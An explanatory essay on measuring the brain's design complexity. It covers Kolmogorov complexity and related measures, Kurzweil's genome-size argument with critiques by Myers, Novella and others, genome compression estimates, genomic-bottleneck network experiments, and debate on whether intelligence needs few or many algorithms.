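The human genome needs a cell to read it, and Microsoft Word needs a processor and an operating system. Conditional complexity, written K(x | y), takes this into account. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. The genome's size is an upper bound on the complexity of inherited human design given a fertilised egg and a womb, whereas Word's size is an upper bound on the complexity of Word given a modern computer. These sizes leave out the complexity of the egg and womb and of the computer, and nobody has measured either.

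As an extreme case, one critic imagined an operating system with Tetris built in that starts the game whenever somebody opens an empty file, which would reduce the size of Tetris to zero. People therefore have to fix the reference machine before they look at the objects. The example doesn't make every figure arbitrary, because a description of that operating system for an ordinary machine would have to include Tetris.

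Even for Tetris, it is hard to estimate how much length the hardware would add to the description. A very small processor has one or two thousand logic gates, and its circuit diagram might take less than 10 kilobytes. But the game also needs a screen and controls, and the manuals for a real games console would take up megabytes. The true figure is probably closer to the lower one, since manuals contain long explanations for human readers and cover features that Tetris doesn't use.

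The genome's 775 megabytes already include the genes for most of the machinery that reads it, such as the enzymes that copy DNA and the ribosomes that build proteins, while Word's file doesn't include the operating system. The genome still needs a first cell of the right kind, since lizard DNA in a human egg would presumably not grow into a lizard. A full description would also need the laws of chemistry, but these are short. Simulating chemistry is extremely slow, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. One estimate puts the whole translation at between 1 and 10 megabytes of C code. That is a guess, as nobody has written such a program, but the true figure would have to be over 200 megabytes to close even the gap between 775 megabytes and a gigabyte.

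A more damaging objection is that Word could probably be much shorter. Its developers care about cost, bugs and speed, and have little reason to save disk space. An early version came on roughly ten floppy disks, or about 14 megabytes, though it did less. Programmers can make software far smaller when size is all that matters. The game .kkrieger, a first-person shooter with detailed textures, lighting, several weapons and enemies, and a soundtrack, fits in less than 100 kilobytes because it generates its scenery from short procedures when it starts. A similar game made with ordinary tools might take up a gigabyte.

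The shortest program that behaves as Word does could be much shorter than the shortest one that reproduces Word's files exactly. It is also the fairer comparison with a human, since no one expects a genome to produce the same person atom for atom.

Malmesbury's conclusion requires an upper bound on the complexity of a human and a lower bound on that of Word, but file size gives only an upper bound for each. Nothing rules out a 100-megabyte program that does everything Word does. In reply to critics, Malmesbury also accepted that the things compared should have the same function, as a butterfly and a butterfly robot would, but a person and a word processor do very different things. The genome also covers only what people inherit, so an adult who has learned a language and a trade could be much more complex than its size suggests. The genome is still a small file by the standards of current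 software.

### Random noise scores highest

A more basic problem with using Kolmogorov complexity to measure brains is that, among strings of the same length, random ones have the highest values, even though a list of coin tosses is not a complex design. Some of the brain's wiring depends on chance, even in identical twins. If chance alone determined whether each of 10¹⁴ possible connections formed, recording the outcome would take 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. Almost all of a brain's Kolmogorov complexity could then come from accidents that an engineer building a mind would have no reason to copy.

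### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett concluded that complexity should be measured by logical depth rather than description length. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) explains logical depth as roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a near-shortest description. A string of a million 1s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. Random noise is also shallow because its shortest program simply contains the noise and prints it. A deep object, such as the final state of a long simulation, is one whose short descriptions all take a long time to run.

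An object is defined as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps contains at least s bits of redundancy. A program can print a deep object quickly by including a full copy of it, but the copy will contain regularities that a shorter, slower program could have generated. Bennett regards the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of an object, so the redundant bits in a faster program are like unsupported assumptions about the object's origin.

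Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. He illustrates this with a flask of sterile nutrient, which will almost never produce bacteria if left alone. If somebody adds a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with them, but this doesn't break the law, because the first bacterium was already deep and the rest are copies.

Bennett also imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with the random-looking output of a fixed program. Everything on that Earth would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program would generate the whole planet, but its organisms would be about as logically deep as real ones. Proving that a brain has a short description would therefore not show how much computation is needed to produce the brain from that description.

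He calls an object "cryptic" if its short description is hard to work out from the object itself. A well-encrypted message is an example, if secure encryption is possible. This property matters more than the description's length to someone trying to reverse-engineer a brain, because a short description is little help if nobody can find it.

Like Kolmogorov complexity, depth cannot be calculated in general. With an enormous amount of computing, one can prove that an object is deep, but not that it is shallow.

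### Effective complexity

Gell-Mann and Lloyd kept length as the measure but tried to leave out the random part. They defined an object's effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) makes this precise by comparing probability models that could have produced the object. Each model has a description length and an entropy, the amount of randomness it leaves open. The sum of the two must be close to the object's Kolmogorov complexity, and the object must be a typical outcome of the model. The effective complexity is the description length of the simplest model that meets both conditions.

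Suppose the object is a list of 10,000 tosses of a biased coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time. Each toss has an entropy of about 0.811 bits. If describing a coin takes 50 bits, three possible models compare as follows:

| Model | Description | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 50 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,050 bits |
| A coin that lands heads three-quarters of the time | 50 bits | 8,113 bits | 8,163 bits |
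| This exact list, with certainty | About 8,160 bits | 0 | About 8,160 bits |

The fair coin fails because its total is nearly 1,900 bits too high. The other two have almost the same total, but the biased coin has a much shorter description, so the effective complexity is 50 bits. Ay and colleagues prove that a completely random string of n bits has an effective complexity of only about log₂ n bits, enough to record its length.

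### Sophistication

Sophistication does much the same with programs in place of probabilities. *Measuring Static Complexity* (Goertzel, 1992) credits the measure to Moshe Koppel. It splits an object's description into a program and the data the program reads. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program among the splits whose total length is close to the object's Kolmogorov complexity. The program is supposed to contain the object's structure, while the data contain its accidental details. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a closely related measure, in which the length of the structural part is the amount of meaningful information in a string.

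The program must finish running, whatever data it receives. Without this rule, a program that runs other programs would work for every object, with the object's shortest description as its data, and every object would have the same tiny sophistication. But a very short program can satisfy the rule by running any other program for at most a trillion steps. Any object whose shortest program produces it within a trillion steps therefore has hardly any sophistication, however intricate it looks.

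Effective complexity has the same weakness. Ay and colleagues show that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length, but that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have an astronomically large logical depth. So any string a computer can produce in a reasonable time from a near-shortest description stays below the threshold.

Gell-Mann and Lloyd responded by letting investigators add constraints that specify which properties a model has to explain rather than leave to chance. A neuroscientist could require any model of a brain to produce brains that can learn to speak. That raises the score, but makes the result depend on the neuroscientist. In *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, the philosopher James McAllister argues that the effective complexity of real data always depends on investigators' interests in this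 way, which he thinks makes it unsuitable as a measure of information. Ashby held a similar view of complexity in general. This dependence is less of a problem for engineers, who have a purpose and can state it, but they can't then present the result as a fact about the brain alone.

### Ranking four objects

Suppose each of these is stored in a file of one gigabyte:

- the positions of the atoms in a perfect crystal
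- random noise
- scenery generated by a 100-kilobyte program like .kkrieger
- the parameters of a language model trained on text that people wrote

| Measure | Order from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Noise, network, scenery, crystal |
| Logical depth | Network, scenery, then noise and crystal |
| Effective complexity, counting the network's skills and the scenery's patterns as regularities | Network, scenery, then noise and crystal |
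| Sophistication | Noise, scenery and crystal all very low, network unknown |

The noise has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 8 billion bits, the scenery at most 800,000, and the crystal perhaps a few hundred. The network's complexity is the hardest to estimate. A gigabyte holds 500 million 16-bit parameters, which could memorise about 1.8 billion bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. This suggests but does not prove that the network's complexity is well above the scenery's. The complexity also depends on how the network was trained. If a network learned only by playing a game against itself, and its training code generated all the "random" choices from a fixed starting number, then rerunning the code would reproduce every parameter. The network's complexity could then be no greater than the length of that code, however large the network was.

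How the network ranks by logical depth is also a matter of judgement. Two things suggest that it is deep. Training it takes far more computation than generating scenery, and the text it learned from contains evidence of a long human history, much as Bennett thinks a single DNA molecule contains evidence of evolution. But if the parameters couldn't be described more briefly than by listing them, the network would be as shallow as the noise.

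A real crystal would rank higher in the first row if the file recorded how each atom vibrates, because those movements are largely random. The level of detail in the file can therefore change the order as much as the choice of measure can.

### The weights of a neural network

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, November 2026) proved a theorem that connects Kolmogorov complexity with the norm of a neural network. The norm, which people routinely measure, is how large the network's weights are overall, such as the sum of their squares. Developers usually push weights towards zero during training, a technique called weight decay, because it tends to make networks perform better on data they haven't seen. Musat wanted to explain why weight decay helps.

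The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers over and over, have unlimited working memory, and store every weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. Take all such networks that compute a given function, and find the one with the smallest norm. If K is the length of the shortest program for the function, then

(smallest sum of |weight|ᵖ) / δᵖ ≈ K / log₂ K,

where p can be any number from 1 upwards, and p = 2 gives the sum of squares. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows without limit. If every weight is either zero or δ, the left side is simply the number of weights that aren't zero.

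The logarithm comes from the positions of those weights. In a large grid that is mostly zeros, the position of each non-zero weight carries about 20 bits of information if there are a million possible positions. Musat proves one half of the theorem by writing a program that lists the positions and values of a network's non-zero weights. For the other half, he stores a program in the pattern of non-zero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs it.

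For a function whose shortest program is a billion bits long, the formula gives about 33 million non-zero weights. The approximation is still poor at that size, because Musat's construction divides K by log₂ K − 4 log₂ log₂ K, which is about 10, instead of by log₂ K, which is about 30. The construction would therefore use about 97 million non-zero weights.

The theorem supports the idea that weight decay favours simple functions, but nobody can use it to calculate the complexity of a real network. It concerns the smallest possible norm, and Musat stresses that it leaves out the training process, which may never find that minimum. No general method could find that minimum, because knowing it would give K almost exactly for complex functions, and K is uncomputable. Many networks also don't loop in the way the theorem requires, although language models that write out intermediate steps before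 answering come close.

A trained network's actual norm gives an upper bound on the complexity of the function the network computes. If N is the norm divided by the step size, the shortest program for that function has at most about N × log₂ N bits, plus a smaller term proportional to N. If the gigabyte network's weights are on average 100 steps away from zero and p = 1, then N is 50 billion and the bound is about 1.8 trillion bits. The size of the network's file, 8 billion bits, is a bound more than 200 times tighter.

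## The argument from the size of the genome

A file of the human genome takes up about 775 megabytes, and Ray Kurzweil thought that the brain's part of it came to about a million lines of code. He presented the argument in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported the steps:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome.
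2. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is about 800 million bytes.
3. Lossless compression, from which a computer can restore the original exactly, reduces this to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
5. 25 million bytes is a million lines of code.

The last step allows 25 bytes per line. Terry Sejnowski, who headed the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough.

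Kurzweil meant his figure of 25 megabytes to describe the brain's innate design. He added that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until somebody filled it with knowledge and trained it. Ganapati also quotes an estimate from the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha that simulating the brain would take 3.2 petabytes (3.2 million gigabytes) of memory, which is 128 million times Kurzweil's figure.

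Kurzweil's figure had changed over the previous decade. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he wrote that a genome of only 12 million bytes specifies the brain. Kurzweil (2007) gave 50 to 100 million bytes for the whole genome and remarked that this was less than Microsoft Word. He compared the genome to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endless detail that a computer draws by repeating one short calculation. He thought that for the cerebellum, the genome only has to describe four types of neuron and one way of arranging them, then repeat the arrangement ten billion times with some random variation. He estimated that this description takes tens of thousands of bytes.

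### Myers's objection and Kurzweil's reply

The developmental biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, rejected the claim that the genome contains the brain's design. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools, with regulatory sequences that make cells respond to their surroundings. He called the genome the data and development the program. The brain takes shape as billions of cells grow and influence one another, so Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain from the genome.

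One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. Kurzweil's compression would reduce its gene to about 12 bytes, but nobody could work out from those bytes what the protein does. Researchers had to find out by experiment, altering one protein and measuring the effect on others. Myers also pointed out that biologists could not yet predict how a protein folds from its sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020, but Myers correctly predicted that no computer would be able to derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by that year.

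These are good reasons to think that nobody could read the brain's design out of the genome, but they have little to do with the design's length. Three base pairs specify each amino acid, so the sequence for RHEB takes up 138 bytes before compression, no matter how many years it takes to discover what the protein does.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He had cited the genome as one of several reasons to think the brain's design was simpler than people assumed when they said a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also said he expected researchers to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), quotes the reply's central claim that the genome limits the information in the brain "prior to the brain’s interaction with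 its environment".

### How far the genome compresses

Lossless compression can't reduce the genome to Kurzweil's 50 million bytes, which would require a saving of about 94 per cent. Dynomight reports in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025) that the best methods save only around 25 per cent when they have no other genome to refer to. That would reduce the genome from 775 megabytes to about 580.

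He had relied on the genome's repetitiveness, citing a sequence called Alu that occurs 300,000 times. But an Alu sequence is only about 300 base pairs long, so 300,000 copies make up 3 per cent of the genome. Later counts found more than a million copies, or about a tenth of the genome. The copies have also picked up different mutations, all of which lossless compression has to record.

Some methods do save more than 99 per cent. Stanford Engineering's *Making personalized medicine practical* describes compressing a person's genome to 2.5 megabytes. The engineers stored a reference genome separately and recorded only where the person's DNA differed from it. Any two people's DNA is about 99.6 per cent identical, so there is little to record. Dynomight notes that this method matches Shannon's definition of information, which depends on how likely a sequence is among all human genomes, whereas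 compression without a reference gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. Because the reference genome is stored separately, the 2.5 megabytes leave out almost everything that makes a human brain different from a lizard's.

Getting down to Kurzweil's 50 million bytes therefore requires leaving out DNA that has no function. Malmesbury, who compared humans with Microsoft Word, used an estimate that natural selection maintains only about 10 per cent of the genome. A tenth of 775 megabytes is 78 megabytes, and reducing that by a further 25 per cent would give 58 megabytes. Kurzweil's figure may be about right, but he could not have reached it by the method he described. In 2007 he said that his compressed genome included the so-called junk, because it affects how cells use genes.

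Dynomight proposes a definition of information that deals with useless DNA directly. Imagine every way of editing the DNA of a human embryo that would still produce a person who looked the same and had the same abilities, then compress each version as far as possible. The length of the shortest result is the information in the genome. Dynomight guesses that at least 75 per cent of the DNA could go, but no more than 98 per cent, and publishes this calculation:

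12 billion bits × 2 bits per nucleotide × (2 to 25 per cent) = 480 million to 6 billion bits,

or 60 to 750 megabytes. (A nucleotide is one letter of DNA.) But the 12 billion bits already include two bits for each of about 6 billion nucleotides, counting the copies from both parents, so the calculation doubles the result by mistake. The corrected version is

12 billion bits × (2 to 25 per cent) = 240 million to 3 billion bits,

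or 30 to 375 megabytes. Kurzweil's 50 megabytes falls just below the published range but inside the corrected one.

The percentages are guesses, as Dynomight admits, and biologists can't yet narrow them down much. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* reports that genes make up barely 2 per cent of the genome, or about 15 megabytes. The rest includes hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. Some are millions of letters away from the genes they affect. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, calls it embarrassing that researchers still don't know where all the enhancers are.

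### The brain's share, and the length of a line

Nobody knows what share of the genome concerns the brain, and there may be no definite answer. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain in *The Genomic Code* that an embryo uses the same proteins in many places. Most traits depend on many genetic variants, and most variants may affect several traits. Growing a brain requires the genes that every cell needs to stay alive, but a programmer writing a simulation might be able to ignore them. Kurzweil's estimate of half could therefore be too low for growing a brain and too high for programming one.

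If the brain accounts for between a tenth and nine-tenths of the genome's corrected 30 to 375 megabytes, its share is between 3 and 338 megabytes. At 25 bytes a line, that is between 120,000 and 13.5 million lines of code.

The conversion to lines also understates the brain's line count, because it treats compressed bytes as if they were ordinary source code. Source code is full of spaces, long names and repeated phrases. If compression shrank it to a quarter of its size, 25 million compressed bytes would hold four million lines instead of one million. A byte of DNA may also specify more or less than a byte of code, which is the reference-machine problem again, and no one has measured the difference. But even 13.5 million lines multiplied by four is only 54 million, about the size of the Chromium browser. The correction for DNA would have to be enormous to reach the trillions of lines that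 Kurzweil was arguing against.

### Whether development adds information

After Kurzweil replied, Myers set out a more serious objection in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process and later interactions keep adding information, the size of the seed can't limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to somebody who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word need very little information.

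A fixed procedure with no outside input can't add information in this way. There are at most 2ⁿ different genomes of n bits, so a fixed procedure can turn them into at most 2ⁿ different brains, and n bits are enough to say which brain came out. Real development does have outside input, and the limit on a brain's Kolmogorov complexity is roughly

K(brain) ≤ genome + first cell and laws of chemistry + chance events + input from the surroundings,

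with each item measured by the bits needed to describe it. Interactions between cells have no entry of their own, however intricate they are, because they follow from the other items. Myers was right that the genome isn't the only source of information, but cells influencing one another don't amount to a further source.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion of Malmesbury's essay. He used the video game Minecraft, which generates a whole landscape from a starting number called a seed. If a particular useful arrangement of blocks at a particular spot takes 100 bits to specify, you would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it, because the game's program isn't designed to produce that arrangement. The program makes landscapes look elaborate without making them useful. Protein folding is also intricate, but random DNA still produces useless proteins.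 Similarly, the formula for the Mandelbrot set, which Kurzweil used as a comparison, draws one endlessly detailed shape, but drawing a cat would require information that the formula doesn't contain.

Byrnes also gave an example from the brain. When a person is malnourished, the brain cuts back a process that burns energy to keep the body warm. This response depends on an innate connection between two particular groups of neurons. The chemistry of proteins does not make that connection more likely than countless useless ones, such as one that gives hungry people goosebumps, so some part of the genome has to specify it. The whole body has only about 20,000 genes, which limits how many such connections a brain can have.

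Learning adds useful information by taking it in from outside. Byrnes compared this with machine learning, where a small amount of training code can produce terabytes of parameters. Myers's processor is a fair analogy for learned content, since programmers supply the operating systems and games that run on it. But Kurzweil had already said that his simulated brain would need training.

Chance contributes the most information if the aim is to describe one particular brain. Myers wrote that pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, share a general form but are each as unique as a snowflake, and that the genome does not specify the differences. Novella similarly objected that the cortex's modules do not simply repeat, since each has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain. If the genome doesn't specify such a pattern, it must come from chance or experience, and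 chance alone is unlikely to produce a useful one. A programmer needs only one line of code to call for random variation, as Kurzweil did in his description of the cerebellum. Recording how every neuron turned out would be necessary only to copy a particular person's brain.

A baby also inherits more than its DNA. The fertilised egg contains proteins, and its DNA comes with packaging that leaves some genes readable and others not. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the parents' genomes directed the making of both, so much of this information is already in the human genome. The same applies to the womb, which the mother grew from her own human genome. Nobody has measured how much of the information is not in the genome. The biologist Adrian Woolfson, quoted in Quanta Magazine, argues that information from outside the genome is just as important as the genome itself. He is talking about predicting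 the traits of a particular organism, which depend on its diet, microbes and, in people, culture, so his claim doesn't show that a description of the general human design is long.

Novella thought the biggest flaw in the argument was its treatment of the environment, because a brain never exists without one. The visual cortex needs visual input, depth perception needs input from both eyes, the motor system needs gravity to work against, and the language areas need exposure to language. Kurzweil wrote of the brain before it interacts with its environment, but no real brain is ever in that state, so his claim that the design is "in the genome" is too strong. But almost every upbringing provides the inputs that every brain needs, and most of them can be described in a few words, such as light falling on two eyes. Zheng and Meister estimated that the visual cortex of the kittens raised among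 vertical stripes had learned about 2 bits from the experience.

Language is an exception, since children need years of exposure to it and it carries a great deal of information. Kurzweil's figure doesn't include that information, but this is hardly an obstacle for AI developers, who already have text containing far more words than any child hears.

### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney agree with Myers that the genome doesn't describe the finished organism. They reject the popular idea that the genome is a blueprint, because parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the building, and a blueprint doesn't explain how to build anything. They also have doubts about calling it a program, because the word suggests explicit instructions carried out in order. A recipe is closer, because it doesn't need to include the chemistry of baking and nobody can bake exactly the same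 cake twice.

Mitchell and Cheney propose instead that the genome works like the compressed layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to squeeze data, such as pictures of horses, through a narrow layer and then expand it again. The narrow layer can't hold every detail, so the network has to learn what horses have in common, and the half that expands the data can then produce pictures of horses that never existed. In their analogy, evolution compresses information into the genome over millions of years, and development expands it. Molecular noise during development makes each individual slightly different. One type of autoencoder gets similar variety by storing a range of likely values instead of exact ones.

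They discuss the limits of the analogy. An autoencoder has one fixed decoder, but an embryo builds new ones as it grows, because each new type of cell uses the same DNA differently. They also leave open how much of development comes from the physics of cells alone. Physics already provides protein folding and membrane tension, so the genome only has to steer them.

This view supports Kurzweil on length, since a compressed model can be far smaller than what it produces, but it gives less support to his conversion of the genome's size into lines of code. A programmer can usually look up what each line of a program does, whereas Mitchell and Cheney think thousands of genetic variants collectively shape each outcome. A programmer would also have to replace the physics that the genome relies on but doesn't encode. Simulating that physics in every cell would be far too slow, so a practical program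 would need shortcuts, and nobody knows how much code those would take.

### The difference from a chimpanzee

Michael Nielsen made a smaller estimate by counting only the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, he puts the difference at roughly 125 million of the genome's 3 billion base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. He compares that to 25 million words of English, or about 30 copies of the King James Bible.

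He then compares it with the connectome. He allows ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections, which comes to about 70 quadrillion bits. The ratio is

(7 × 10¹⁶) / (1.25 × 10⁸) ≈ 560 million,

which he rounds to half a billion. The result depends heavily on those ten numbers. If each connection holds 4.7 bits, as Bartol and colleagues estimated for synapses in a rat's hippocampus, the ratio becomes

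(4.7 × 10¹⁴) / (1.25 × 10⁸) ≈ 3.8 million.

Both calculations use the same genome and the same number of connections, but the second ratio is smaller by a factor of about 150. Neither ratio shows how far development expands an innate design, because the connectome also contains the effects of learning and chance. Nielsen's more cautious conclusion, that the genome can specify only the brain's broad architecture and basic principles, holds for either ratio.

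The figure of 125 million bits is also uncertain. Two bits can encode which letter a human has at a given position, but not where that position is. If the 125 million differences were scattered at random, recording their positions would take about 750 million more bits. But many of them lie in long stretches that one species has and the other lacks, and locating these stretches takes far fewer bits. Leaving out differences that have no function would reduce the figure further.

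More importantly, the figure estimates the human brain's conditional complexity given the chimpanzee's. A list of the changes between them would help only someone who could already build a chimpanzee's brain, and no one can. Nielsen acknowledges that the key to intelligence might lie mostly in what the two species share, since their lineages separated only about five million years ago, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the difference. If he is wrong, Kurzweil's approach of counting the whole genome is safer.

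### Squeezing a network through a small genome

The genome of the small worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for each possible connection would take 302², or about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits. *A critique of pure learning* notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

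The human genome is too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. *Lost in translation* compares about 6 × 10⁹ bits in the genome with at least 10¹⁴ bits for the brain's synapses and calls the gap an "information chasm". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a list of the cortex's connections would take up about 260 terabytes, or some 335,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring, and a rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can cover a grid of any size. Such simple rules explain repetitive tissue, but they don't explain how a spider can build a web without being taught. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a short set of rules could produce a network with a specific skill.

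They used two artificial networks. The large one, representing the brain, performed a task, while the small one, representing the genome, generated the large one's parameters. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that growing nerve cells use to recognise each other. The small network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair set all the connection strengths in the large network.

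The researchers were looking for a small network that minimised

J = E₀ + γH,

where E₀ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the amount of information in the small network, and γ sets how much a shorter genome is worth compared with fewer errors. In practice they fixed the small network's size and reduced the error as far as they could. They trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to imitate the resulting parameters, used it to generate a new large network, and started again. For the image tasks, they did this 500 times.

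| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| The same, with a smaller genome | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3.3 million | 492-fold | Close to trained play | Full trained play |
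| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to trained running | Full trained running |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either image task. The digit network's score fell to that level when the researchers shuffled its generated parameters, so the small network had encoded which connections should be strong, not just how many. In BeamRider, performance stayed good up to about 3,500-fold compression.

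Ordinary training often taught the simulated cheetah odd ways of moving forward, such as gliding along upside down. With the compressed networks it ran normally, seemingly because the short genome could not encode the odd movements. When the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger, networks that started from the compressed version also adapted faster than those that started from the full one.

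These results show that a short description can produce a large network with a real skill, which Kurzweil's argument requires and Myers doubted. They don't show that someone could write the description without training a network. Shuvaev and colleagues used ordinary training data, and the small network encoded what the large one had learned from it, whereas in nature that information had to come from evolution.

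The compressed networks started with higher scores but did not learn any faster. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as a network that had started from random parameters and reached the same score. A network that began with the compressed design for digits was slightly slower at learning to recognise clothes than one that began with random parameters. The compressed design for photographs, however, helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as the full set of parameters did. The experiments are therefore a better model for an innate skill, such as a spider's web-building, than for a child's mind, because much of what the human genome has to provide is an ability to learn. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that future versions could compress the learning rules as well as the wiring.

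Their method differs from evolution, as they point out, because what the large network learns directly changes its genome, whereas animals do not pass on what they learn through their DNA. The researchers also chose the large network's overall layout themselves, and the compression figures count only parameters, not the code that describes the layout.

Other researchers have since varied the design. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the small network gives a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a fixed value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the idea to a network made of separate modules with internal feedback. On both tasks tested, the networks that came through the bottleneck performed as well as directly trained ones, and their parameters were far more compressible. Unexpectedly, within each module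 of the directly trained networks, the parameters for the easier task were harder to compress than those for the more difficult one.

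## Whether intelligence needs a few algorithms or a great many

The size of the genome suggests that the brain's innate design would take at most tens of millions of lines of code. An intelligent machine might need nearly all of that design or only a small part of it. Some researchers think intelligence comes from a great many mechanisms, and that someone would have to work out each one. Others think it comes mainly from a few learning algorithms, and that most of the remaining design runs the body or handles details.

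### The case for many mechanisms

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, developed his Society of Mind theory in the 1970s and 1980s. He proposed that intelligence comes from a large number of simple processes, which he called agents, that work in very different ways. Neural Networks and Deep Learning quotes him as writing, "The trick is that there is no trick." He later supported his view with anatomy, arguing that the brain has hundreds of regions with different parts in different arrangements, and that many of them contribute to different mental activities. He concluded that words like "intelligence" and "understanding" refer to complicated assemblies of machinery.

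The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by treating the brain as software. In *How Good 99% Brains?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes two ways to measure how much of a system each part accounts for. One is the part's share of the lines of code, which roughly reflects how much a person must understand to write and maintain it. The other is its share of the resources the system uses, such as memory and processor time.

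A small part of a program's code can do most of its computation. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is about 200 lines of Python that train a tiny language model to invent names. When the trained model invents a six-letter name, it performs an average of about 3,700 multiplications per letter. One two-line function, which multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, performs 3,504 of them. So 1 per cent of the program does about 94 per cent of the multiplying. Somebody who understood only that function could explain most of the processor's work without knowing that the program learns anything.

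Hanson argued that a brain region's volume reflects the resources it uses, not its lines of code. Activity is roughly similar throughout the brain, which he thought would be unlikely if volume reflected code. The regions that are easiest to understand probably contain the least code, so the easiest quarter of the brain might hold 1 per cent of the code or less. Researchers could understand 99 per cent of the brain's volume and still be a long way from building anything as capable as the brain. He was therefore not optimistic that human-level AI would arrive before whole brain emulation, which copies the code without anyone having to understand it.

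This is a good argument against measuring progress in neuroscience by volume, but it doesn't show that the brain contains a lot of code. A small region that nobody understands could have a short design or a long one. Hanson expected a long one by analogy with software. Programs that can do more kinds of things usually have more lines, and even a baby's brain can do far more kinds of things than most software. The analogy depends on the fact that programmers normally add abilities to software one at a time.

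Overcoming Bias' *How Does Brain Code Differ?* gives a reason why the total amount of code in the brain might be limited. A programmer who needs a new function can start a blank file, because memory is plentiful. Evolution never separated software from hardware, so it could add code only by growing more brain, deleting something, or organising existing code more efficiently. Hanson thinks that eons of this made the brain's code well organised and hard to take apart. Overcoming Bias' *A Tangled Task Future* describes the brain as a limited set of mental tools, though a very wide one by the standards of most software, that work together far better than the parts of programs do. If he is right, the brain might contain a moderate number of lines of code and still be very hard to copy piece by piece.

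Hanson also expected AI to progress gradually. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he argued that the more modules a mind has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them. Ecosystems, economies and large programs mostly improve through many small changes, and he expected the same of AI.

### The case for a few algorithms

Michael Nielsen, whose comparison of human and chimpanzee DNA suggested that the brain's basic principles are within human grasp, leans towards a simple algorithm. He points out that planets, comets and falling objects seemed to behave in unrelated ways until Newton explained them with a few laws. The brain's regions might likewise differ because common principles produce different results in different places. The analogy shows only that Minsky's conclusion doesn't follow from the anatomy. Nielsen admits that the evidence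 is inconclusive and that he prefers the simple view partly because optimists try more things. Even so, he does not believe that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, or a neural network with a really simple description, that implements AI.

John Carmack, the lead programmer of *Doom* and *Quake*, allowed for a somewhat longer program. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack* (2022) that the code for AGI would probably be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions", which one person could write, unlike a web browser or an operating system. He guessed that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He assumed that the program would have many graphics processors and a great deal of data, and that people would then educate the result. His estimate therefore covers the training code but not what the system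 learns.

Open Philanthropy's staff made the same distinction when they spoke to Hanson. They thought the first extremely capable AI might be quite complicated, but that a small set of learning algorithms could have produced the complexity. A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post made the related point that programmers can write a few formulas for the areas of shapes because their own brains have already done the learning. Training a network for such tasks would waste effort, so, on this view, the history of ordinary software is weak evidence about the best way to build something that has to work out its own formulas.

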